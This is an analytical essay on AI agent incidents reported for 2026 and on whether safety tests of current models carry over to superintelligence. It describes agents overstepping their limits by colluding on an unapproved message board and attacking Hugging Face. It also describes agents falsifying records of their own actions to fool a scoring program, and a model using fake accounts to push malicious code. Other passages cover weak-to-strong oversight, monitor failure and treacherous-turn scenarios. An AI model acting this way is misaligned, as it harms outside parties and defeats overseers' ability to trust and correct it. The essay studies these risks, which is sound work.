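In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up and used an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

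Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. They had found a way to work out the required answers without doing the tasks, but believed the scoring program would check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. But OpenAI had not set up the check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

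More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, but the 700 agents that took part were at most a few per cent of all those OpenAI launched. Most of the others may never have found the board, so the lower figure does not show that they would have refused.

In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is a problem for the view that good conduct will carry over because models understand what people want, since these agents understood and still took part.

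Some agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out having missed larger ones. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Cotra, who also took part, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that typical cheating six months earlier had involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she felt this incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She pictures a takeover in which agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, then gain control of its later models. The percentage is an impression, and it depends on another jump of similar size in scale,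 cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. But Cotra had seen the evidence first-hand, and the investigation had proved several of her own expectations wrong.

### The British test and its replays

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its tests. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, which involved several models.

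Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs by that model. If both counts cover the same set of runs, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and the other models in about 1% of theirs. Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

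AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified an attack by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people involved were part of the test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

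The belief that everything was simulated is a doubtful excuse, because if the model had consistently held it, it would not have answered that an attack would harm real people. The model may instead have produced the belief because it permitted what the model was already inclined to do, as people sometimes do when they want to break a rule.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement. Awareness alone is not a simple explanation, because a model that thinks it is in a test may hold back if it believes somebody is watching or attack if it believes nobody will get hurt. Mythos 5 also thought it was in a simulation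 and used this as a reason to attack.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Its methods included deceiving software developers with fake identities. The two companies' results do not support a general rule that models behave worse, or better, as they become more capable.

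Such conduct is rare across all of a company's records, partly because models seldom have the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, so the rate was roughly one in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, though, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. Three of the cases came from about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, a rate of one in 47,000. In all four cases, Anthropic's partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the people who set up the tests share the blame.

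### Early signs or ordinary faults

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe the agents of that summer as secret "civilizations" that cheated, gathered resources and chose leaders. The description fits the scale of events at OpenAI, but the agents' goal was to pass a test, and developers had already seen much weaker models cheat for the same reason.

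None of this shows much sign of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. The Hugging Face agents acted as soon as they saw an advantage and left a long record of what they had done. This is fairly good evidence that they had no long-term plan against their developers. It is weaker evidence about a more capable model, which would be better at keeping such a plan out of the record.

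The incidents fit the sharp left turn better, though not perfectly, because skills in hacking and teamwork carried over to a situation nobody had planned, while restraint did not. But that may not have been a failure to generalise. If training had rewarded models for finishing tasks by any means that worked, they had learned persistence and cheating, which carried over as well as their skills did.

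The incidents best match the third mechanism, in which new abilities expose an old flaw. The same pursuit of a passing score that can lead a weak model to edit its own test can lead hundreds of stronger models to break into another company. On this reading, the incidents are ordinary faults that greater ability made much more serious, and developers might correct them by changing what they reward.

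That is only partly reassuring. Before 2026, a developer could reasonably have assumed that a cheating model would spoil its own results and do little else. By July this was no longer true, so in this respect the change was a difference in kind, even though the underlying fault was old. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity from human investigators if they had focused on it. If she is right, they already had most of the ability that a treacherous turn requires and mainly lacked the motive.

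## Whether tests of today's systems apply to superintelligence

After the incidents of summer 2026, researchers could study what the agents had done, and developers could change how they trained the next models. People have made most technologies safe this way, by correcting faults as they appear. In practice, the dispute over a difference in kind is about whether developers can keep correcting faults in each new model until they reach superintelligence.

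### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that tests of today's systems do not apply to superintelligence. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they warn about any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides AI development into a period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a later one when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can safely experiment only in the first period, but their methods have to work on the first attempt in the second, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

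A weak AI can see that it has no realistic way to take over, so its good behaviour does not show what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by giving him pretend power over a town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, then misuse his power once he has an army.

Developers could trick a weak AI into believing that it can take over, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI that matters is one developers couldn't fool. They also think that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. A good theory of how AIs think might predict, from laboratory results, how an AI would act with real power. But nobody could have tested the theory under those conditions, and by then the AI might have changed a great deal or designed successors that work differently.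 Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another, since people would get only one attempt at setting this up.

One analogy is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. For an object moving as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the true value. One of the few early warnings was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. A regulator would have found it hard to stop a project because of such a small discrepancy.

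The analogy shows that a long record of success can end when conditions change, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as they did with some space probes. They think this requires understanding a system much better than anyone understands AI.

### Why the argument does not need a jump

None of this requires AI to improve suddenly. AI could improve gradually and still pass a point beyond which people can't correct it, just as a space probe climbs gradually but eventually passes out of technicians' reach. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the AIs in the book's disaster scenario cannot improve themselves much, and become vastly superintelligent only well after people have lost control.

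Suppose a company builds 20 models, each slightly better than the last, and each has a 10% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss. The company can repair the first 15, but the last five are strong enough to prevent repairs. The chance that at least one of those five has a serious fault is 41%. If the company learns enough from the first 15 to cut the fault rate in the last five to 1%, that chance falls to 5%. Slower progress would give the company more models to study and more time to study them. The disagreement is over how much of what it learns would still apply to the last five.

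### Whether intermediate systems narrow the gap

Some critics doubt that there is a single point of no return. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out all the times they worked. The omission would make sense if one failure ended everything, as in the book's image of people climbing a ladder in the dark and getting a reward at each rung until the top one explodes and kills everyone. The critic replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this.

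The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support, because they were serious enough to alarm people but mild enough to recover from. If mistakes gradually become harder to correct, developers should see more failures of this kind, under conditions increasingly close to those of superintelligence. But all this experience comes from less capable systems, and having managed those safely is little evidence about how capable a system must be before mistakes can no longer be corrected.

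A second reply is that people will not have to align a superintelligence themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people only need to align AI about as capable as they are. That AI could then build a slightly more capable successor that it could still trust, perhaps with the training methods people had used or with better ones it had invented. Each successor could do the same. But an undetected fault in one system could affect every later one, because each would help to train the next.

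Other critics object to how the book argues. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could kill everyone if it did not specifically want people to live well, but says the book should have done more to defend its later assumptions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that the theory can't be proven wrong. If no test on a weaker AI can count against the theory, it is hard to see what could, other than building a superintelligence.

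That complaint is partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the misconduct of 2026 as a warning but give little weight to the good conduct of most models most of the time. They have some reason to weigh the two differently, since a method that fails under easy conditions will probably fail under hard ones, while one that works under easy conditions may still fail under hard ones. But anyone who argues this way should also say what evidence from today's models would make them less worried.

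### DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* depends on being able to test and correct AI systems. It therefore relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI abilities will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" with the inputs to AI development. If so, DeepMind can extend current trends to see roughly which abilities are coming and prepare for them. For example, it could strengthen the isolation of its test environments before a model is able to escape from them.

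Besides the rarity of jumps in other technologies, DeepMind offers three kinds of evidence:

- **Broad scores:** Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Owen (2024) found that forecasts of total scores on broad benchmarks, over a tenfold increase in computing power, could be off by as much as 20 points.
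- **Single tasks:** Most reported cases of emergence involve gains of no more than 50 percentage points. DeepMind found only a few in which a model went from guessing to over 90%, and its two examples each involved about ten times more computing power.
- **Proposed causes:** DeepMind considers the specific arguments for a future jump weak. The one it finds most compelling is that reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once.

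The first two kinds of evidence are about ordinary increases in scale. An error of 20 points is also large enough to hide an important new ability. DeepMind concedes too that partial-credit scores, which make progress look smooth, may not predict the all-or-nothing results that matter in practice.

Under its plan, DeepMind considers a sudden improvement acceptable if it does not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, if such surprises are rare, and if each is limited to a narrow ability. A model that suddenly became good at finding software flaws might still be too bad at long-term planning to do much harm with them. The attack on Hugging Face fits these conditions awkwardly, because broad measures of ability gave little warning of it and Cotra was surprised by its combination of scale, cooperation and ambition.

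The assumption sets no limit on speed in calendar time, so faster progress does not by itself violate it. But if AI takes over AI research, people will have less time to react, so DeepMind expects AI to do much of the safety work too. Suppose people need six months to test the safety of each new generation, and new generations arrive every month. To keep up, AI would have to do five-sixths of the work, even if it did its share instantly. People would then rely on AI systems to judge whether other AI systems were safe.

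A new paradigm would be more damaging. DeepMind writes that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate and that it would have to fundamentally rethink its approach. Frequent surprises could also make adequate safety margins impractical. Someone outside the company might find a way to make a model already on sale much more capable, suddenly giving its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

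Even if the assumption is correct, it does not rebut Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because it is about ability. A model's ability could grow smoothly until people can no longer correct it, and its conduct could change at that point, as in a treacherous turn. DeepMind does not claim to have solved this problem. Its plan covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work.

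DeepMind expects AI systems to help align their successors, but warns that only a model that is actually aligned would do its best at this. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm directly, but the model could still sabotage safety research in ways that are hard to notice, because new results are hard to verify.

### How well weak supervisors oversee stronger models

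Plans of this kind depend on weaker supervisors getting good behaviour out of stronger models. Researchers can study this now by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. They then measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers this training closed. If the supervisor scores 60% and GPT-4 scores 90% when trained on correct answers, a score of 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers closes half the gap.

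On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap with a method that encouraged it to keep its own answers when they differed from its supervisor's. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. This result is more worrying because companies use such predictions to train their models. On chess puzzles, larger student models recovered a smaller share of the gap under the same supervisor.

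A student model can therefore do better than its teacher, at least on some tasks. But GPT-4 had no incentive to deceive its supervisor, GPT-2, and could not easily predict GPT-2's mistakes. A superintelligence might predict human mistakes very well, and training it on human judgments would then reward it for repeating them.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in strength between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They had models of different strengths play four games that pit one against the other, and rated their strength in Elo points. They also modelled chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. The table gives their estimates for a final model 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer.

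| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated conflict | 9.4% |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9%. The estimates fell further for stronger models. Debate may do best because a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, but the overseer still failed almost half the time in debate.

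A simple calculation can show when dividing the gap into smaller steps would help, assuming that each step follows the Elo formula, all the steps have to succeed, and one failure does not make another more likely. The overseer may also have a built-in advantage, such as being able to read the other model's internal activity or run the same test a thousand times.

| Overseer's advantage | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
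|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage, and in this example they never help much. With a total gap of 4,000 points and an overseer advantage of 800, all 20 steps of 200 points would succeed only 54% of the time. That figure applies if any failure is final, and developers' chances are far better if they can notice a failed step and repeat it.

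In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An AI overseer may therefore miss the same errors as the model it is checking.

AI might also find better ways to supervise AI. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, using two small open models as supervisor and student. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with the 23% human researchers had recovered in a week. This is good evidence that AI can help with this research, as critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But some agents tried to cheat, for example by running code against tests to read off the right answers. The agents' best method also brought no statistically significant improvement when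 Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, which shows that results from small models can fail to carry over to a much larger one that is still far short of superintelligence.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already have to decide how far to trust such lessons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models. It argues, in part, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic lists as one limitation of this inference that abilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

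In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

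The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Limited ability is a good reason to consider a current model safe, but it cannot apply to a superintelligence, which would be far better than people at hacking, planning and deception. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If a later model is equally likely to be misaligned but would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were, the risk is 5%, or fifty times as high.

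To bring the risk back to 0.1%, developers would have to reduce the chance of serious misalignment from 10% to 0.2%. They would also need to know that they had succeeded. If their only evidence were their track record, they would need about 1,500 separately trained models in a row without serious misalignment to be 95% confident. A million tests of one model would not be a substitute, because they would all be tests of a model with the same faults. No company has trained anything like 1,500 frontier models, and each one would have to resemble a superintelligence closely enough for its result to be relevant.

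How discouraging this is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic could do what is needed if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. If developers cannot rely on a model's limited ability or a long enough record of good behavior, they would need to understand why it behaves well and whether that reason would still hold once it could get away with behaving badly.
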